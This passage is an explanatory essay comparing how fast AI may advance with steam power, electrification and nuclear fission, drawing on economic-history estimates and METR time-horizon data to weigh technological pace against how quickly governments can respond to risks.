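# Will AI speed up technological progress more than steam, electricity and computers did, and what would that mean for risk?

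## What it means for one technology to be faster than another

Steam engines, electric power and computers each changed how most of the economy works, and each took decades to do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be the next such technology. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and AI researchers have disagreed about whether AI will change the economy just as slowly or much faster. The disagreement is about safety as well as prosperity, because a technology that changes quickly leaves people less time to find out what can go wrong with it.

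"Fast" can describe how quickly a technology improves, how quickly people adopt it, or how quickly they benefit from it. Engineers can improve a machine quickly while hardly anyone buys it, and firms can buy it quickly but gain little from it for years. Comparing AI with steam therefore requires defining each kind of speed.

### General-purpose technologies and inventions that help people invent

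Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. The label comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced it in 1995. Such a technology has three marks: people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

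Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a feedback loop that connects the three marks. When producers improve the technology, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive, and the resulting inventions give producers reason to improve the technology again. These inventions can be new forms of business organisation as well as machines. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) classes the three-masted sailing ship of the fifteenth century as a general-purpose technology, and one of the inventions the ship prompted was the joint-stock company, which large trading firms used to finance their voyages.

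Baily and colleagues, who work at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, use the light bulb as an example of a technology that is not general-purpose. Better lighting makes nearly all work a little safer and easier, so output per hour rises as workplaces install bulbs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full gain is 2 percent and that bulbs take twenty years to reach every workplace. Growth in output per hour would be about 0.1 percentage points higher for those twenty years and then return to its old rate, though workers would remain 2 percent more productive. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer, because engineers keep improving it and users keep inventing things that build on it.

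Other technologies raise growth by making research itself more productive. Such a technology is usually called an invention of a method of invention. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called the discovery of hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) explains that breeders had found a procedure that they could use to produce a suitable variety for each locality and later try on other crops. Lenses are an older example. They helped people see when used in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they opened up subjects that nobody had been able to study.

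A technology can belong to one category and not the other. Cockburn and colleagues class self-driving vehicles as potentially general-purpose, but not as an invention of a method of invention. The reverse is true of the genetically engineered laboratory mouse, which transformed biomedical research but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data, the technique behind today's AI) could be both, and that only a handful of earlier technologies had been. They called their discussion largely speculative.

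Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, make the same case for generative AI, the kind that produces text, computer code or images. To show that it is a general-purpose technology, they cite rising use among firms and workers, the falling cost of a given level of performance, and the products companies have built on the models, such as software agents that read and edit a programmer's files without step-by-step instruction. To show that it helps with research, they note that it can fill in the damaged parts of an image from an imperfect telescope, extract attitudes from large bodies of text, or simulate equipment that would otherwise need a laboratory. It can also draft a grant application, though they leave open whether this still saves time once the draft has been checked.

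Baily and colleagues have better evidence for the first half of the argument than for the second. To show that generative AI helps research, they cite the number of AI patents, the share of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that are requests from scientists, and the number of companies that mention AI close to words like "research" or "discover" when they talk to investors (about 60 a quarter from 2023). The patent count mostly measures research on AI. The other two indicate that researchers use AI, but don't show that they discover more because of it. Baily and colleagues called their evidence "substantial" in 2025 and "suggestive" in 2026, and "suggestive" describes these indicators better.

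### Four ways to be fast

Suppose that generative AI does belong in both categories. It could still be fast or slow in four separate respects.

*Development speed* is how fast the technology itself improves, from the first demonstration to a usable product and beyond. *Diffusion* is its spread among people and firms, measured by surveys of how many use it and how much. The *productivity lag* is the time between the first practical use and a visible rise in output per hour. *General acceleration* is a rise in the rate of invention across many fields, including fields far from the technology's own. A new method of inventing can cause this if enough researchers adopt it.

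A technology can spread widely before it raises productivity, because buying it is often the easy part. Agrawal and colleagues review research on "co-invention", meaning the new procedures, software and forms of organisation that a firm has to work out before a technology raises its productivity. For example, a survey of diffusion would count every American hospital that installed electronic medical records as an adopter, but the savings appeared only after several years and went mainly to larger hospitals and those in cities with plenty of health-IT workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, and little benefit.

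The history of computing shows an even wider gap between how fast a technology develops and how soon it raises productivity. Judging by its falling costs, computing developed quickly almost from the start. By the end of the 1940s, engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design, and the cost of computing had begun to fall steadily. But according to Baily and colleagues, the surge in output per hour that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later.

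The same gap appears in forecasts of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and expect the three to follow different timelines. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Neither date is very reliable, since the survey is now old and a change of wording alone could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. But wording effects of that size can't explain a gap of 69 years. Many respondents evidently expected a long delay between machines becoming able to do all human work and the economy using them to do it.

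General acceleration also has to be measured against a baseline. Output per hour was already growing before generative AI, partly because of earlier computing and machine learning, and Baily and colleagues warn that those technologies' contribution may be shrinking. If it is, generative AI has to contribute as much as they did to keep growth steady, and more than that to accelerate it.

### Doubling times

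For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the handiest measure of speed is its doubling time, the time it takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity doubles 12/d times in a year and so grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). Small differences in d compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
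| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Twenty-four months is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The shorter times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system should have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of the longest horizons at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The unrounded figure is 196 days, closer to six and a half months, which would mean growth of 3.6 times a year. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by the journalist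 Hamza Faisal (2026), reports the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

A drop in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would mean that exponential growth had sped up. But part of such a drop can come from changes to the test tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the November update again added longer tasks. A tenfold increase in time horizon is also not a tenfold gain in usefulness, let alone in output per hour.

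One can also use the formula to calculate doubling time from growth. Baily and colleagues give the example of a graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models. In 2007, $349 bought 0.3 trillion operations a second, and in 2024, $299 bought 15.1 trillion. Computing power per dollar thus rose about 59-fold in 17 years, doubling roughly every 35 months. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months over part of the same period. The development speed of AI therefore depends on whether one measures chips, training methods or the tasks that the finished model can do.

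### Two expectations

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, and others, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, because AI systems can do research, including the research that produces better AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Cotra adds that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

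The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as steam, electricity and computers did, because organisations and habits change slowly even if the models improve quickly. Baily and colleagues are more hopeful about the eventual gains, but they also wrote in 2025 that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

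These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about development speed and general acceleration, and the second is mainly about diffusion and the productivity lag. AI could double the pace of research inside a few companies while most firms are still learning to use the previous year's model. The positions do disagree about whether AI that does research can also shorten the reorganising, testing and building that slowed every earlier general-purpose technology.

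### Pace and response time

Whether a technology's speed makes it dangerous depends on how its pace compares with the response time, which is how long people and institutions need to notice a danger and bring it under control. If a new capability starts to do serious harm two years after the first warning signs, a government that needs one year to respond has time to spare. When development speeds up threefold, the two years shrink to eight months, and a government that still needs a year will be too late. It would act in time if its response also sped up threefold, to four months.

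Routine oversight falls further behind as the doubling time shortens. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every 24 months, a regulator who examines them once a year will find it 1.4 times as long as at the last inspection. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it will be ten times as long, and the rules in force will have been written for the earlier systems.

Something similar has already happened to people who write assessments. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. According to Sarma and colleagues, it needed two updates that autumn because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly cycle. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They recommend near-continuous monitoring, along with triggers that governments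 set in advance, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. Triggers save time because officials make part of the decision before the danger arrives. But even a government that notices a danger early may still take years to bring it under control.

The danger determines which of the four speeds to compare with the response time. Job losses come with diffusion, so a government can watch the labour market and adjust as the effects appear, which is roughly what Sarma and colleagues advise. For safety and security, they advise governments to base their response on what AI systems can do. A new tool for breaking into computers becomes dangerous once a single hostile group has it, which can happen long before most firms adopt the technology or productivity statistics change.

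## Steam and electric power: why the gains took decades

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam raised British productivity most after 1850. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but on the usual account American factories gained most from it in the 1920s. The largest gains therefore came after about eighty years for steam and about forty for electricity, and the delays had different causes. Steam's gains came slowly mainly because engineers needed generations to make steam power cheap. Electric motors became practical much sooner, and most of the delay came from rebuilding factories to use them.

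### Steam became cheap slowly

Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine pumped water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the cylinder so that the steam condensed and the outside air pushed the piston into the vacuum. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. Both used low-pressure steam. High-pressure engines cut the figure to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth, but they needed much better boilers. Arthur Woolf pioneered them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that tin mines would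 pay for an engine that saved it. They made no economic sense for textile mills near the coalfields until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, once the theory of heat had explained why it saved fuel.

In a typical Lancashire mill, one horsepower of steam power cost about £20 a year in 1800 and still cost about £20 in 1830. It fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. From 1830 to 1910 the cost halved about every 34 years, compared with about every 35 months for computing power on graphics processors, according to Baily and colleagues.

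Steam was at first more expensive than waterwheels for many purposes. British steam engines supplied 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 160,000 in 1830, when they first matched water power. Steam power doubled about every 14 years over that period but did little for the economy because it started from such a low base. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, when steam supplied nine times as much power as water, almost half of all steam power was used in mining and cotton textiles. Farming and services other than transport hardly used it. American manufacturers had even better rivers to draw on, and steam did not become cheaper than water in most of the country until the 1850s.

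### What steam added to British growth

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam. The method adds together two contributions.

One contribution comes from giving each worker more steam power. Crafts estimated it by multiplying the yearly growth in steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and the income share was 1.2 percent, so the contribution was about 0.06 percentage points a year.

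The other contribution comes from steam power getting cheaper, which frees resources for other uses. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period gives about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of national output. Over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts then did equivalent calculations for railways, which ran entirely on steam at first.

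| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added to yearly growth in British output per worker, as Crafts estimates them.*

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. In its best twenty years, it may have supplied about a third of growth, since Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by a little over 1 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Most of steam's contribution in those years came from railways, which spread much faster than engines did through industry. The first major line opened in 1830, and the main routes were in place by the early 1850s. Railways needed new track, but they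 didn't require thousands of existing mills to change how they worked.

The working paper puts the lag between Watt's engine and its major effect at about eighty years, while the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt. Counted from 1769, the two figures fall at either end of the 1850–70 peak, so they don't really conflict.

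Growth accounting misses the productivity that other industries gain from a technology without paying for it. Crafts argues that steam produced very little of this before 1850. The big advances in textile machinery originally used other forms of power, and canals had already made cities like Birmingham and Manchester possible. Steam probably produced more of these gains after 1850. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, ran more steadily than its predecessors and made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in large plants. Counting such gains would make steam look more important, but its effect would look even later. Growth accounting also doesn't measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, since the money spent on engines and railways would have gone into something else.

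For most of the eighty years that steam took to pay off, the low-pressure engine was worth its cost in only a few industries, and people elsewhere were right to ignore it. So I wouldn't read the table as evidence that inventions always take that long to pay off.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

American factories of the 1880s had a different problem, which Devine (1983) reconstructs in *From Shafts to Wires* from engineering journals of the time. A single steam engine or waterwheel turned a set of steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole system turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes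 the whole factory. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes made for the belts.

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885, and by the early 1890s they were common, though far from universal. But at first they only replaced the steam engine. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the shafts for 1,200 looms, and everything between the motor and the looms was as it had been under steam. Owners kept their shafts and belts because they were familiar with the faults, and because a motor let them use distant water power by replacing only the engine.

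The next step was group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt it because so much power went into turning idle shafting. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors by 1892. In 1893 the company won a contract for a mill in South Carolina with a plan for 17 motors on the ceiling, although its bid was the most expensive. Group drive let a factory shut down one department while running another. The factory could also have wings and separate workshops that would have been hard to reach with a central shaft.

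Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But Devine puts fuel for power at only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent. Any large gain had to come from something other than saving fuel.

The larger gain came from putting a motor on each machine, known as unit drive. Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move heavy pieces through space that belts had filled. Workers had better light and cleaner air and could control the speed of their machines more precisely, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These firms had chosen to convert and were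 pleased with the result, so the average factory may have gained less. But even a fraction of such a gain would have been worth more than the entire saving in coal.

Engineers understood most of this by 1904. Unit drive nevertheless became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. In an earlier memorandum, Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the horsepower figures from which one can calculate how motors displaced steam:

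| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines and turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% |
| 1919 | 53% | 41% |
| 1929 | 78% | 18% |
| 1939 | 86% | 11% |

*Share of the power capacity that drove machinery in American manufacturing. Water and internal combustion engines supplied the rest.*

The figures measure the spread of motors, not how factories used them. A motor that turned an old line shaft counts as electric, even if the factory's own steam engine generated the current. The later shares also somewhat overstate how much of the work electric motors did, because unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive for the same machines. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of the group.

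### Why manufacturers waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric power before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. In an invented example, an existing steam-driven mill has running costs of $100 per bale of cloth. A new electric mill has running costs of only $80, plus $30 to pay for the building and machines. Someone building a new mill would choose electricity at $110 a bale over steam at $130. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so continuing with steam costs $100 a bale and switching costs $110. That owner is right to keep using steam until the old equipment wears out or electricity saves more than $30 a bale in running costs. According to Devine, a Maine shoe factory still drove its machines from a line shaft in 1962.

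Motors were also of limited use without other investments. Toolmakers had built their machines around belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. An engineer complained that year that machine tools needed a complete redesign, but in textbooks from 1928 this was still described as only a trend. Cheap power also required investment outside the factory. Factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it, because utilities had built large steam turbines and connected enough customers to keep them running. David and Wright add that the change was partly political, because state regulation freed utilities from town governments and so made it easier to build regional networks and raise money for them.

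Manufacturers also had to work out what electricity was good for. Wengenroth (1993) recounts in *How They Won the Market* that early enthusiasts hoped motors would revive small workshops and end the concentration of industry in large plants. Manufacturers first treated electricity as a way to bring power to the building and only later as a reason to rearrange what was inside. Even then they needed help. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, which it probably would not have done if its customers could easily have done the work themselves.

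These causes made one another worse. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign a lathe for factories that didn't yet exist, and factory owners had less reason to rebuild while lathes still came with pulleys. Better motors alone would not have broken this deadlock. Electricity differs most from steam in this respect. Devine points out that the earlier switch from water to steam left the shafts and belts in place, so a mill could adopt steam without reorganising. If steam engines had become cheap fifty years sooner, much of the productivity lag for steam would have disappeared, but faster progress in motors would have done far less to shorten the lag for electricity.

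Countries that electrified later could shorten the process, though. Britain established its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its factories had electrified about as fully as America's. David and Wright attribute this to Britain's position as a follower, able to adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Learning must then have accounted for a good part of the American delay, since British firms could skip it.

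### The surge of the 1920s, and a dispute about it

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains came after a long delay. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he drew a parallel between the electric generator and the computer for economists puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. A short version followed in 1990 and became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

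The strongest evidence for David's account comes from American manufacturing after 1919. David and Wright measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't explain. It was less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already boomed in the previous decade. One would expect such a broad rise from a technology that every factory could use.

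Output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in ten years. Unit drive would have contributed to that rise, because it let firms do without heavy shafting, put up lighter buildings and run their machines for more of the day. David and Wright find that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

David and Wright also credit changes in the labor market and investment. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it by law. Relative to general prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and worked harder to keep them. Investment was also strong, so firms had the money to build new plants. David and Wright think that electrification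 and the changes in the labor market reinforced each other, since an electrified factory needed reliable workers and made them more productive. That is plausible, but it means we can't work out electricity's own contribution from the 5 percent.

Britain electrified about as thoroughly as the United States but gained less. Total factor productivity in its manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 0.6 percent before 1914. David and Wright suspect that schooling was part of the reason. American industry could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them.

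*Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) challenges David and Wright's dates more directly. It tests their argument on the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, using a statistical filter to separate the lasting trend in output per worker from booms and slumps. In the American figures, the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924 and then levelled off at the higher rate, so part of the rapid growth of the 1920s was a boom. When Ristuccia and Solomou compared whole cycles instead, growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 1889–1906 to 2.2 percent in 1906–29. Growth still accelerated, but by much less than David and Wright report for output per hour, where it rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in the 1920s.

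The evidence from the other countries is mixed. Japanese growth in output per worker rose from 0.9 percent a year before 1927 to 3.1 percent in the eleven years after. British growth picked up in the late 1920s and reached 2.5 percent a year in the 1930s. Growth in German manufacturing was 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, no real improvement on its good years before the war. Ristuccia and Solomou blame wartime damage for Germany's failure to return to its earlier path. They still conclude that growth accelerated as electricity spread, and that this happened first in America because electricity spread fastest there.

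If they are right about 1906, some of the gain arrived while group drive was still the leading method and motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power. The lag would then be nearer 25 years than 40. The exact date is somewhat uncertain, because a filter of this kind can spread a sudden change across the years around it. Their results weaken the idea of one dramatic decade more than they weaken David's explanation of the delay, which rests on Devine's evidence about what happened inside the factories. Economists still rely on that explanation. For example, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites both David and Devine for its account of electrification.

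### Boiler explosions

High pressure made steam power worthwhile, but it also made boilers more dangerous. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point. If a boiler's shell splits, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once, with enough force to bring down a building. According to Crafts's figures, maximum pressures in British textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900, so the hazard grew while people were trying to control it.

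The danger of boiler explosions was known early on. Watt distrusted high-pressure steam, and in 1803 a boiler built by his rival Richard Trevithick exploded at Greenwich and killed several men. After a steamboat blew up at Norwich in 1817, a House of Commons committee recommended inspections and safety valves, but Parliament passed no law. Mill owners in Manchester set up a voluntary inspection association in the 1850s. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for official inquiries after accidents, but inspection of factory boilers did not become generally compulsory until the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, 84 years after the committee's report.

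The United States regulated boilers sooner on its rivers, where the deaths were harder to ignore. Explosions on American steamboats killed roughly 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed an inspection law in 1838 but gave inspectors no proper standard to apply. A second law, in 1852, required pressure tests and licensed engineers on passenger steamers. Despite this law, the worst disaster came in April 1865, when the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons.

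Factory boilers took longer to regulate than boilers on the rivers, where a serious law came about 36 years after the first deadly explosions. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted detailed boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, which gave other states a common standard to adopt.

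Steam was the slowest of the technologies compared here, and its danger was obvious. Governments had time to control it but still took decades, partly because engineers disagreed about why boilers burst and partly because owners resisted inspection. The delay did less harm than it could have because each explosion killed only the people nearby, so engineers and legislators could learn from one accident before the next.

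## Nuclear fission: from discovery to weapon in under seven years

Boilers became a bigger danger as more factories and ships used them, but nuclear fission could destroy a city as soon as the first bombs were ready, when the technology had hardly spread and had no other practical use. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, in December 1938. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed well over 100,000 people. It had built only four bombs by then, including one it used for a test, and no other country had any.

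Controlling fission took much longer than building the bomb, and so did using it for electricity:

| Event | Date | Years after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 | 4 |
| First test and use of the bomb | July–August 1945 | 6.6 |
| American plan for international control | June 1946 | 7.5 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 10.7 |
| First nuclear power station on a public grid | June 1954 | 15.5 |
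| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | July 1968 | 29.5 |
| Treaty enters into force | March 1970 | 31.2 |
| Nuclear power's largest share of world electricity | 1996 | about 57 |

### From a laboratory result to a weapon

Fission could have been discovered in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium and split some of the atoms without realising it. Fermi thought the products were new, heavier elements, and won a Nobel Prize partly for them. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did similar experiments and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) describes how nobody expected this. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden from the Nazis, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split.

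The news spread within weeks. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Niels Bohr and a colleague brought it to New York on January 16, 1939, and ten days later Bohr and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington. By March, three teams had shown that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others, so a chain reaction looked possible. The physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues since January to keep such results secret. A group in Paris published anyway, so this first attempt to control the technology failed within months.

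Money came slowly at first. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and in October 1939 a government committee promised $6,000 for experiments. Szilard estimated the graphite alone would cost $33,000. The following year the US Navy provided $100,000 for research on separating uranium, and Fermi's group, now at Columbia University, received a $40,000 contract.

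Many scientists still doubted that a bomb was practical. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A bomb needs the rare uranium-235, which is chemically identical and only slightly lighter, so the two are hard to separate. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of pure uranium-235, not tons. Their memo led Britain to set up a committee, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was probably feasible. Roosevelt heard of the results in October. He approved production of the bomb in January 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.

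The remaining work took three and a half years. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942, and Roosevelt approved detailed plans for the production plants less than four weeks later. On July 16, 1945, Los Alamos scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium and had a simpler design, which its builders trusted without a full test.

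### Why it went so fast

Physicists had spent the 1930s studying the nucleus, so they could explain fission almost as soon as it was discovered. Bohr and John Wheeler published a detailed theory nine months later. That theory and small experiments were good enough for the US government to start building a plutonium industry when chemists had made only specks of plutonium.

Most of the money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, took 63 percent of it, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, took 4 percent. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work best, so the army built plants for three methods of separating uranium and for making plutonium. A company would usually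 have tried the most promising method first. Trying them all at once cost far more but meant that no single failure could hold up the project.

Good physics was not enough to produce a bomb by 1945. The American project employed over 130,000 people, yet the United States spent about three times as much on tanks. Countries with less to spend fell behind. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Britain began the first concerted bomb programme, paused it because it needed the resources elsewhere in the war, and then joined the American project as a junior partner. Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, never got far.

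The bomb also avoided most of what had delayed the electric motor. Its only customer was the government that had ordered it, which didn't have to reorganise thousands of workplaces or wait for old equipment to wear out. But the builders relied on industries that had taken decades to grow. The plants at Oak Ridge, for example, needed huge amounts of electricity, and the government chose the site partly because dams in the Tennessee Valley could supply it.

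### Controlling the bomb

In 1944, before the bomb existed, Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. Neither did. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked five consultants for a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. In just over seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They started from the premise that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and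 that no country could keep a monopoly on it. They didn't think inspectors could police national programmes that were free to make bomb material, so they proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, and inspectors would not need to guess its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. According to the Department of Energy's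 *Negotiating International Control*, neither side changed its position in the following six months. Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed for several independent reasons, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. If so, a quicker report would not have helped. The experts needed weeks to work out a response, but the governments that had to carry it out did not trust each other enough to act first.

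The American lead was shrinking faster than officials expected. In March 1946, Acheson's committee, which included Bush and Conant, wrote that it seriously doubted whether any country besides Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years. The Soviet Union tested one less than three and a half years later, on August 29, 1949. Spies had helped the Soviets, among them Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The world's stockpile grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, doubling roughly every eighteen months.

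The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, nearly 25 years after Hiroshima. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they received access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty relies on much the same kind of inspection that the consultants had thought inadequate in 1946.

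Fewer countries have built the bomb than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a possible future in which 15 to 25 countries had it by the 1970s, and today nine do. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to the many governments that weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made that choice easier, but it can't explain why there were only five declared nuclear powers before it existed. Because bomb material was hard to make, governments had time that diplomacy had not given them.

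### Electricity came later

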